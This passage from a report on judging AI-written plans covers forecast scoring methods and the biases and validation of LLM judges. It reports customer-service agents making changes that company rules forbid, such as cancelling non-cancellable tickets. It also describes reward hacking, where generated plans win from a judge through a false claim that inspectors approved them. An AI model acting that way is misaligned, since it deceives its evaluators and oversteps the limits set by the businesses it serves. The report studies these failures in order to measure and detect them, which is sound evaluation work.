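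Planners can also cheat by colluding. Suppose 20 of the 100 planners secretly agree to name Plan F as the best and to predict that only 1 percent will do so. The other 80 choose other plans and predict 5 percent for F. With equal weight on the two parts of the score, each conspirator gets 1.28 points and each honest planner gets −0.32.

*Reciprocal scoring* is simpler. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Each forecaster should expect the others to research the question properly, so the best strategy is to do the same. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The table shows each group's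 median error, on a scale where lower is better and 0 is the unscored group's average.

| What the prize depended on | Error of the best guess | Error of the full range of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring produced better forecasts than no scoring on both measures. It did about as well as scoring against real events on the best guess, and slightly but significantly worse on the full range. This is good evidence that the reward makes people try. However, the superforecasters whom participants had to predict were competing for accuracy on real events. When a question will never resolve, each group can only try to predict the other's forecasts, which is a harder test of the method.

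Karger and colleagues then had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on a ranking that the researchers think has held up well. Their convergence is weak evidence that the ranking is accurate, because the forecasters were paid to converge. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the method to assess long-range scenarios and the quality of explanations, where there would be even less to check the results against.

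The method can fail even when everyone is honest. If forecasters expect each other to do only a quick web search, each does best by doing the same. A forecaster who knows something the others don't has a reason to leave it out. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team will probably find what any one forecaster knows. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, all of them will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. A large team can help find an obscure newspaper article, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone learned in training. Two friends on opposite teams can also agree on a number, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous.

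*Proxy scores* replace the missing outcome with an estimate of its probability, such as the average of many forecasts. If an event's true probability is *p* and someone forecasts *f*, the expected Brier score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part is the same for everyone, so the forecaster closest to *p* does best on average. A proxy score uses (*f* − *q*)², where *q* is the estimate. If *q* is not too high or too low on average, and its errors are unrelated to the forecasts, this ranks people in the same order in the long run. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found with data from a large forecasting tournament that proxy scores could compete with ordinary scores when there were few questions. This makes sense because luck strongly affects scores based on only a few outcomes. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around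 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that similarity to other forecasters can identify talented ones before any events resolve.

A biased proxy can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true chance that the fuel road will close for three days is 30 percent, the engineer says 30 percent and the planner says 5 percent. If the proxy is the crowd's average and that average is 25 percent, the engineer's penalty is 0.0025 and the planner's is 0.04. If the crowd forgets about floods and its average is 5 percent, the engineer's penalty is 0.0625 and the planner's is zero.

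All these scores can help the managers find experts who answered carelessly or who know little about what informed people think, but a high score doesn't show that informed people are right. When an expert gets a low score, the managers have reason to ask for an explanation before giving the answer less weight, because the one person who knows about the flood will also get a low score.

### Partial outcomes

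Part of the outcome can often be observed early. The hospital can run its generators for eight hours, telephone the night staff without warning and ask the fuel company to deliver during the next storm. Researchers did something similar when they carried out AI-written research ideas to see whether reviewers' scores had predicted the results. The managers should decide in advance which results would count in a plan's favour, or they will be tempted to pick those that suit their favourite. Six plans are too few for a precise answer. The panel's ranking and the ranking from the drills could look quite similar by chance, and the correlation between them has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

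A scenario contains many separate claims, some of which can be checked early. Suppose an AI system writes a ten-year scenario for the region's power grid, and the managers count 40 predictions in it. After a year they can check 12, and 9 of those (75 percent) turn out to be right, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 95 percent. They should report that they checked only 12 of the 40 predictions, because the early ones are usually the easiest to predict correctly.

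They also need something to compare the 9 with. If a person who assumed that nothing would change had got 8 right, getting 9 right shows very little foresight. Likewise, AI forecasters that can see a market's price before they answer need to be compared with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026, 442 forecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test, had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, and the two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. A forecaster could therefore have matched or beaten nearly everyone by copying the price.

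To test the panel and not just the scenario, the managers should have asked the experts beforehand which claims they thought likely. Suppose the experts picked 8 of the 12, and 7 of those came true, as did 2 of the other 4. This would be only weak evidence of good judgment, because people choosing 8 claims at random would do at least this well about one time in four. Repeating the exercise with ten scenarios would be a much better test, provided that they don't all depend on the same few events.

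If the experts do well over many claims, the managers have a reason to trust them on similar questions over similar periods. Success in judging claims about next year's fuel prices is much weaker evidence that they can judge claims about the state of the grid in ten years, as Tetlock's results for political experts suggest. It is easier to generalize from a bad record. Experts who can't tell which claims will come true within a year have given the managers no reason to believe them on claims about ten years from now.

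## What LLM judges get right and wrong

The managers can test an LLM judge with the same planted flaws and degraded copies they use to test a panel of experts. By late 2026, researchers had tried LLM judges on professional documents, student essays, customer service and philosophical arguments. The best judges come fairly close to experts on some of this work, but they make systematic errors. Running the same judge again does not reveal these errors.

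### Setting up a judge

To have a model score Plan C, the managers write a *prompt*. It contains the plan, the task it was meant to solve, the rubric and the required answer format, such as "Give a fuel score from 0 to 4 and one sentence of reasons." The prompt can also include background facts or a plan that experts have already scored. The judge may score one plan at a time, choose the better of two, or check one small criterion at a time, as GPT-4.1 does for HealthBench.

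A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word according to probabilities it assigns to the possible words. At a *temperature* of zero it always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others, so Plan C might get a 3 on one run and a 2 on the next. The managers can run the judge several times and average the scores. If the software shows the probabilities, they need only one run. Suppose the probabilities are 30 percent for a 2, 60 percent for a 3 and 10 percent for a 4. The expected score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8.

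When the judge compares two plans, the managers should run it twice, swapping the order of the plans the second time. If it picks whichever plan comes first in each run, they can count the result as a tie.

### Professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and produces something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. Nobody told them which was which, but some could probably guess, because Grok's work occasionally included its name. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average.

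*GDPval* reported in 2025 that graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In the 2026 update, the top model reached roughly 74 percent.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, though it still recommended expert comparison. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave two graders 1 point for the same answer, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and 0 for opposite answers. Agreement averaged 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between the grader and an expert. Random answers would score about 50 percent when the two pieces of work are evenly matched, so above that level the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that experts achieved with one another. These figures leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, for example because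 it had no internet access.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now runs GDPval-AA, a version in which LLM judges make all the comparisons. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026 and set the scale so that human experts' work scores about 1,000. A higher score means that LLM judges preferred the model's work to the experts'. This is weaker evidence than the 74 percent in OpenAI's update, which came from professionals' judgments. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models in its wider index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

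### One plain rubric or an elaborate pipeline

Developers often try to improve a judge by adding steps. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from RAND, compared five ways of giving a judge its instructions:

- **Plain rubric:** the judge gets the experts' rubric in a single prompt.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
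- **Weighted criteria:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software chooses their weights.
- **One item at a time:** the judge marks each required item as present or absent.
- **Tuned prompt:** software tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice answers.

They tested these on texts that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA sequences. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

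| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Tuned prompt | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The plain rubric was best or nearly best on every task. On essays and biology, several other methods did about as well, and most of the plain rubric's advantage comes from a few very large failures by the other methods on other tasks. On the DNA task, four different models had the same error, 18.8 percent, when they used the tuned prompt. This would be unlikely if they had judged each attempt on its merits, so the prompt may have led them all to give nearly every attempt the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning fitted the practice answers too closely, since one model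 had written those answers and another had scored them.

Checking one item at a time did help some weaker models. On biology, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent. All the judges in the study were older models that do not reason at length before answering, and newer ones may handle complicated instructions better. The managers should start with the plain rubric and keep an extra step only if it makes the judge agree more closely with experts on plans that were not used to design it.

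With the plain rubric, GPT-4.1 was also at least as accurate as non-experts, whose error was 15.9 percent on essays and 18.7 percent on biology, and it cost less than a thousandth as much. But there were only three non-experts for each subject, and the difference on biology was not significant after statistical adjustment.

### Marking undergraduate essays

OpRaise, a project led by psychologists at Cambridge, tested three newer judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 761 psychology essays that three universities had already marked. The researchers tried prompts ranging from one sentence to a full rubric with the expected spread of marks, and used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model (University of Cambridge). This table, from OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, compares the three models' combined marks with the official ones.

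| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

Over all 761 essays, the models and the examiners chose the same degree class (one of five broad grades, from a First to a Fail) about 44 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that Cambridge's result was better because its marks covered the narrowest range, which makes the class easier to get right. Anyone who read only the Cambridge figures would therefore expect too much of the same models at other universities.

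The models' marks were closer to the middle than the examiners' marks. On average, every model gave several points less to essays that examiners had marked 75, and several points more to essays they had marked 50. Some of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because human marks contain random errors, and the essays with the highest marks have, on average, been marked too high. If the average mark is 60 and the marks have a reliability of 0.6, essays marked 75 deserve 60 + 0.6 × 15 = 69 on average, so a perfect judge would seem to undervalue them by 6 points.

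With the same reliability of 0.6, a perfect judge's marks would have 0.77 times the spread of the examiners' (the square root of 0.6). The spread of the models' marks ranged from 0.47 times the examiners', for Gemini at Cambridge, to 0.82 times, for Claude at Nottingham. Examiners' errors could explain Claude's figure, but they could explain Gemini's only if the examiners' marks had a reliability of about 0.2, so some of the narrowing probably comes from the models. For the hospital, a judge that scores every plan between 5 and 7 would be least useful for the excellent plan and the dangerous one, which matter most.

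### A judge can repeat the same mistake

OpRaise also had the models mark 100 of the essays again over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99 percent of the time, Claude 98 percent and GPT-5.4 84 percent. Examiners would struggle to be so consistent, but the models kept giving marks that differed from the official ones.

Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out how far a consistent judge can be from the truth. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their bookings and orders. The benchmark specifies what the customer database should contain at the end of each conversation, so it can check whether the agent did the right thing. Im collected 2,160 conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini read each one twice and pass or fail it, without access to the answers.

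The judge repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent of conversations. It passed about 95 percent of conversations, and random verdicts at that rate would repeat about 90 percent of the time and match the benchmark about 53 percent of the time. The judge was therefore barely better than chance at telling good conversations from bad. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

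The benchmark's scoring is imperfect too. Im and a colleague labelled by hand whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the conversations. With the results adjusted to represent the whole set, the benchmark agreed with their labels 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the judge.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the company's rules forbade, such as cancelling a non-cancellable ticket. The customers got what they wanted, and those conversations ended politely. Im gave several judges the full text of all 120 conversations, with and without the company's rules. Im also tried a simple program that only compared whether the agent should have made a change with whether it did.

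| Judge | Forbidden changes it passed, of 11 | Correct conversations it failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rules | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was better overall than GPT-4.1-mini, but giving it the rules made it mark most of the correct conversations as failures. The program had an unfair advantage because it had access to an answer key showing whether the agent should make a change in each conversation. The managers could still copy the idea, and should use simple arithmetic instead of a judge wherever it can check part of a plan, such as litres of fuel.

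### Agreement about models, disagreement about texts

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts by 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. They made 105,600 evaluations, including repeats at 11 temperatures. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72, and the absolute-agreement ICC, which also falls when one judge scores more harshly than another, was 0.67.

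Averaging explains most of the difference. If two judges' scores for a text typically differ by 1.5 points at random, their averages over 100 texts will differ by only about 0.15. Some of the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, and differences of 0.15 hardly affected the ranking. A company can therefore trust a judge to choose between very unequal models, even if a hospital can't trust the same judge to choose between six plans.

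Rankings become less stable when the systems are closer in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, compared five LLM judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking based on human votes. The two judges closest to the human ranking disagreed with it on 2 of the 36 pairs of systems, and the worst disagreed on 15. On individual comparisons, the median kappa between judge and human was only 0.22.

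An LLM judge's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its individual results change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical test, both times at a temperature of zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts.

Song and colleagues think that much of the agreement between judges is misleading, a problem they call *Evaluation Illusion*. In their view, judges write detailed critiques but base their scores on fluency, formatting and a confident tone. Their best example is an investor pitch for a Chinese company offering private tutoring to schoolchildren. Claude gave it 9.3 and Gemini 9.9, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. When the judges first had to write down what they knew about the subject and create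 their own rubric, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

This procedure also reduced agreement in general, from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement had been shallow. But judges who write separate rubrics are scoring by different criteria, so they would agree less even if their earlier scores had been sound. In the most independent version of the test, agreement was only about 0.24, and giving the judges the same five headings more than doubled it. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. The tutoring example shows that strong judges can agree on a high score while missing a fatal flaw, and that asking them for relevant knowledge first can help some of them find it.

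### Position, length, self-preference and leniency

Some LLM judges favour an answer because of its position in the pair. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, but GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, choosing one position about 58 percent of the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away, even though it was among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.99 between runs. Norman and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have changed the results. Running every comparison in both orders corrects most of the problem.

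**Length.** The same study found almost no relation between an answer's length and a judge's choice, with correlations below 0.011 for every model. Older judge models had markedly preferred long answers. But OpRaise found that models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had longer sentences or used a wider vocabulary, while examiners' marks were nearly unrelated to these features. Both studies included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the different results probably come from the task. A model may ignore length when choosing between two short answers but still reward it when marking a single essay.

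**Self-preference.** A judge may prefer text from its own model family, perhaps because it resembles what the judge would have written. The evidence for recent models is thinner. In GDPval, the grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts less often than they agreed with one another, and the gap was largest on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research on self-preference, but the gap doesn't show whether the grader was too generous to those models or too harsh.

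The managers can test whether judges favour their own model family by using judges and plans from two developers. Suppose GPT gives GPT's plans an average of 7.5 and Claude's plans 6.5, while Claude gives both groups an average of 7. If neither judge favoured its own family, the difference between the groups would be the same for both judges. At least one of them is therefore biased, and ratings from experts would show which.

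**Leniency.** GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on customer service are an extreme case, but other LLM judges are lenient too. In a study of 50 bioscience essays, two versions of ChatGPT gave higher marks on average than human markers (Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026)). Leniency matters most when there is a pass mark. A model's leniency can also change. GPT-5.6 Sol went from lenient to harsh when it was given the company's rules, so the managers would have to measure leniency again after every change of model or prompt.

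### Why three models can be a weak panel

Taking a majority vote among several models can correct for one model's quirks, but not for mistakes that all the models share. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20 percent of dangerously flawed plans. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will accept only 10.4 percent. But if half of each judge's mistakes are on plans that fool every judge, and the rest are independent, the majority will accept 13.1 percent. A thousand such judges would still accept 10 percent.

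Language models may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them with similar methods. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) warns that models may agree because they share a bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for a certain position, and not because they are right.

OpRaise's three models agreed more with one another than with the examiners. That alone doesn't prove they shared errors, because chance errors in the examiners' marks would lower agreement with any model, even a perfect one. Better evidence of shared errors is that all three models pulled marks towards the middle, and combining them didn't correct this.

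A panel like the one in GDPval-AA therefore helps correct one judge's biases, such as a bias toward work from its own model family, but not a bias toward polished writing that all the judges share. The managers can find out which kind of error they have by comparing each judge's scores with the experts' scores on the same plans. If the judges err on the same plans, adding a fuel calculator or a nurse will improve the panel more than adding a fourth model.

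### Training a judge on expert ratings

Training can remove some of these errors. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, on the expert-rated critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments in LMCA. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers calculated its score by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. Training moved those probabilities towards the expert's rating, with some credit for nearby digits because the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

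The researchers trained the judge on some of the critiques and tested it on others. One test included 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated as nearly worthless, at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the judge gave 29 percent of them at least 0.9. After training, it gave none of them a score that high, although with only 58 critiques the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The untrained judge gave at least 0.9 to only 10 percent of equally poor critiques written by people, which suggests it was partly responding to the fluent style of the model-written ones.

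The 29 percent figure probably overstates how often the untrained judge would be fooled in ordinary use. LMCA used judge models to filter critiques before adding them to the dataset, so the worthless critiques that got through tended to be ones that judges overrate.

The trained judge kept its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests it hadn't merely learned to distrust a certain style. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, but they improved when the researchers trained one version for longer. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Anthropic's much larger Opus 4.8, which remained the better judge. The training used only a few hundred rated critiques, so even a small set of expert ratings can be worth collecting.

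Because one person gave most of LMCA's ratings, a model trained on them will also learn any consistent mistakes she makes, and testing it against her other ratings won't reveal those mistakes.

### Optimising against the judge

Evaluators often use a judge's scores to improve the system it is judging. They may generate many plans and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as rewards in training. Both methods favor plans that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

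Suppose one AI-written plan in a thousand contains a sentence that makes the judge give full marks, such as a false statement that inspectors have already approved the plan. If the managers generate 10 plans, the chance that at least one contains such a sentence is about 1 percent. If they generate 5,000 and pick the one with the highest score, the chance is over 99 percent, so the judge's rare mistake almost certainly decides which plan wins. Training has a similar effect, because it makes the AI more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including the false statement.

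A little optimisation can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of a model's four attempts at each GDPval task, and also told the model to check its work more carefully. Experts then preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often, although the instructions may account for most of the gain.

Song and colleagues tested stronger optimisation by training a model on judges' ordinary preferences. Its quality rose until step 400 and then declined. When the judges first wrote down relevant knowledge, the decline began only after step 1,200. The experiment used a single small model and had no human ratings to confirm the changes in quality, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also calls this kind of decline a major challenge for anyone who uses its judge to train other models, an experiment that has yet to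 be done.

The managers can watch for the problem by keeping some experts out of the process. Every so often, those experts score a random sample of the newest plans without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's average keeps rising while the experts' average stays level or falls, the system is getting higher scores from the judge without getting better at planning for a power cut.

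## Deciding whether an LLM judge can replace the panel

With six plans, the managers don't need an LLM judge, because testing one would take longer than reading the plans. But suppose a national health service has 2,000 AI-written plans, and its experts have time to read a few hundred. The experts can rate a random sample, and the health service can compare a judge's ratings of those plans with theirs before deciding what to use the judge for. A badly designed comparison can make a weak judge look better than the experts, so the health service should first work out what a good result would look like.

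### Step 1: Compare the judge with one expert

Researchers often report how well a judge's scores correlate with the average of several experts' scores, next to how well the experts correlate with one another. This favours the judge, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores. If any two experts correlate at *r*, another expert who is just as good will correlate with the average of *k* experts at

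*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 16 experts correlate with each other at 0.40, another typical expert would correlate with their average at 0.40 × 4 / √7, or 0.60. A judge that correlates with that average at 0.55 is therefore worse than a typical expert, even though 0.55 is higher than the 0.40 between experts. The table shows the result for smaller panels, along with the highest possible correlation, which a judge would reach by reproducing the experts' shared view exactly.

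| Experts in the average | Another expert | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 score AI-written business advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To check the judge, they asked 16 practising managers to score the advice on ten business problems. On average, one manager's scores correlated with another's at only 0.158, while the judge's scores correlated with the managers' average at 0.715. The researchers concluded that the judge follows the panel's overall opinion more consistently than one manager follows another.

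By the formula, one more manager would correlate with the average at about 0.34. Averaging therefore explains about a third of the gap between 0.158 and 0.715, and the rest suggests that the judge followed the shared view better than a typical manager did. The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten problems. A direct test would correlate each manager with the average of the other 15, and the judge with those same averages.

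The judge was much worse at matching the level of the managers' scores. Its average score was 3.53 and theirs was 4.58, and it came within one point of their average in only 57.5 percent of cases. A judge that gave everything a 4 would have done better, coming within one point at least 79 percent of the time, because the managers' scores were so close to the maximum. Ozturk Birim and colleagues nevertheless call their judge's result acceptable. Their judge might be useful for ranking advice, but not for applying a pass mark.

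OpenAI avoided the averaging problem in GDPval by comparing its automated grader with one expert at a time. The health service should do the same, or hold out each expert in turn.

### Step 2: Separate clear cases from disputed ones

A single agreement figure can hide poor performance on easy cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed three studies of LLM judges that rate programmers' work. In one study, six people and GPT-4 scored 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, on how well they explained the reason for the change. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

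| How far apart the six scores were | Raters with one another | One rater with the median of the other five | GPT-4 with the median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| **All messages** | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the disputed messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the raters' 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters' other figure, 0.40, makes GPT-4's lead look much larger but is a less fair comparison. On the clearer messages, GPT-4 did worse than people. The raters' figures of 1.00 are unfair to GPT-4, because He and colleagues put messages in that group only if all six raters agreed. When they formed the groups using only the other five raters, the held-out rater's agreement on the clearest messages fell to 0.76, but GPT-4 was still significantly below it.

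Selecting cases on which the experts disagreed can also make an LLM judge look good. Suppose three people toss coins, and a researcher keeps only the rounds in which the first two got different results. In those rounds, the first two never agree, while the third agrees with each of them about half the time, even though all the coins are the same.

He and colleagues found this effect in ratings of code summaries (short descriptions of what a piece of code does). On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement was 0.43 higher than the human baseline. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and chose the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge's" lead was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's leads on the same summaries were only 0.26 and 0.30.

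Newer models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several AI agents each beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. He and colleagues recommend claiming that a judge can replace people only for the tasks, criteria and levels of consensus where it has proved reliable, and keeping human review for disputed items.

That advice is hard to follow with a new plan, because nobody knows yet whether experts would disagree about it. The health service can use its sample to learn which criteria and kinds of plan tend to divide the experts, and have people judge those.

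He and colleagues also offer a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, on which random scoring gets 0 and agreement as close as that between human raters gets 1. It gives more weight to items that people agree on. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item that three people scored 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one scored 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one scored 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. Having a single score makes judges easier to rank, but a judge could do well on it and still be useless for the disputed plans.

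### Step 3: Let experts mark every answer they would defend

Most rating forms allow only one answer, which researchers call *forced choice*. An expert who thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible has to pick one, whereas a *response set* lets them tick both.

Suppose 100 experts answer the question "Does this plan protect dialysis patients well enough?" Twenty would defend only "yes", 30 only "no", and 50 either answer. If the form allows only one answer, 40 of those 50 choose "no" to be cautious. The health service also runs two LLM judges many times on the same question. Judge A rates only "yes", only "no", or both answers as defensible in the same proportions as the experts, but usually chooses "yes" when it rates both as defensible. Judge B never rates both as defensible.

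| | Chooses "yes" when forced | Would defend "yes" | Would defend "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Judge A | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Judge B | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Judge A accepts the same answers as the experts and differs only in how it breaks ties. Judge B rejects "yes" more than twice as often as the experts do, yet a standard comparison would favour it because its forced answers match theirs exactly.

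Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this situation *rating indeterminacy*. In an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), they split the path from an expert's opinion to the recorded answer into three parts:

1. The expert has a set of answers that they would defend after careful thought.
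2. Slips can change that set.
3. A form that allows one answer makes the expert choose from whatever is left.

In symbols, *O* = *F*(*Eθ*), where *θ* lists the share of experts who hold each set of defensible answers, *E* contains the probabilities of slips, *F* contains the probabilities of choosing each answer from a set, and *O* lists the share of each recorded answer. The example has no slips, so the share of "yes" answers is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30. Many other combinations of *θ* and *F* would also give 0.30. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, the recorded answers determine *θ* only if the form has an option for every possible set. For a yes/no question, adding a "both are defensible" option is enough.

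In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation could select a judge that performed up to 31 percent worse than the one their method selected. An earlier version of the paper reported 34 percent, based on one task in which five models judged whether online comments were toxic. Raters had each given only one answer per comment, so that figure depended on an assumption about how many would also have accepted another answer. If 30 percent of those who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted it, standard validation selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions to allow or block comments matched people's 55 percent of the time. Mistral Small's matched 84 percent of the time. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude's decisions matched people's 61 percent of the time and Mistral Small's only 6 percent.

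The health service should therefore ask its experts instead of guessing. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form with all the options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form without them. However, an expert can tick everything to avoid a hard decision, and would then agree with any judge. If an expert does this often, the health service should ask for reasons.

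### Step 4: Apply a replacement test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result for whether an LLM can replace human raters, a decision that an agreement figure alone can't settle. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one expert, and find out for each plan whether the judge or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. If they are equally close, both count as having done at least as well as the other.
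2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well, and how often the expert did.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the expert's figure minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost, and for experts it is 0.2.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

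Suppose the health service leaves out an engineer and compares her with the judge on 100 plans. She is closer to the other experts on 27, the judge is closer on 25, and they tie on 48. Ties count for both, so she scores 0.75 and the judge scores 0.73. The judge is behind by 0.02, significantly less than the allowance of 0.20 (*p* = 0.007), so it wins this comparison. With three experts, it has to win at least one of the other two comparisons as well.

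A judge can pass the test and still be worse than an expert. Suppose the health service compares the judge with the engineer on 400 plans. The engineer is closer on 160, the judge is closer on 120, and they tie on 120. Her lead of 0.10 (40 of 400 plans) is statistically significant, but the judge still wins because that lead is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.20. A hospital might accept that gap for the clarity of a plan's instructions but not for the safety of patients on ventilators. The hospital can use a smaller allowance, but it will then need to compare more plans.

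Calderon and colleagues tested six then-current models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of instructions, but the overall results hid large differences between criteria. All the models that examined pictures of skin lesions passed on colour but struggled with shape (for example, whether a lesion was asymmetrical). All the models that rated emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers failed on four of the ten criteria. The health service should therefore test the judge on fuel, care and staffing separately.

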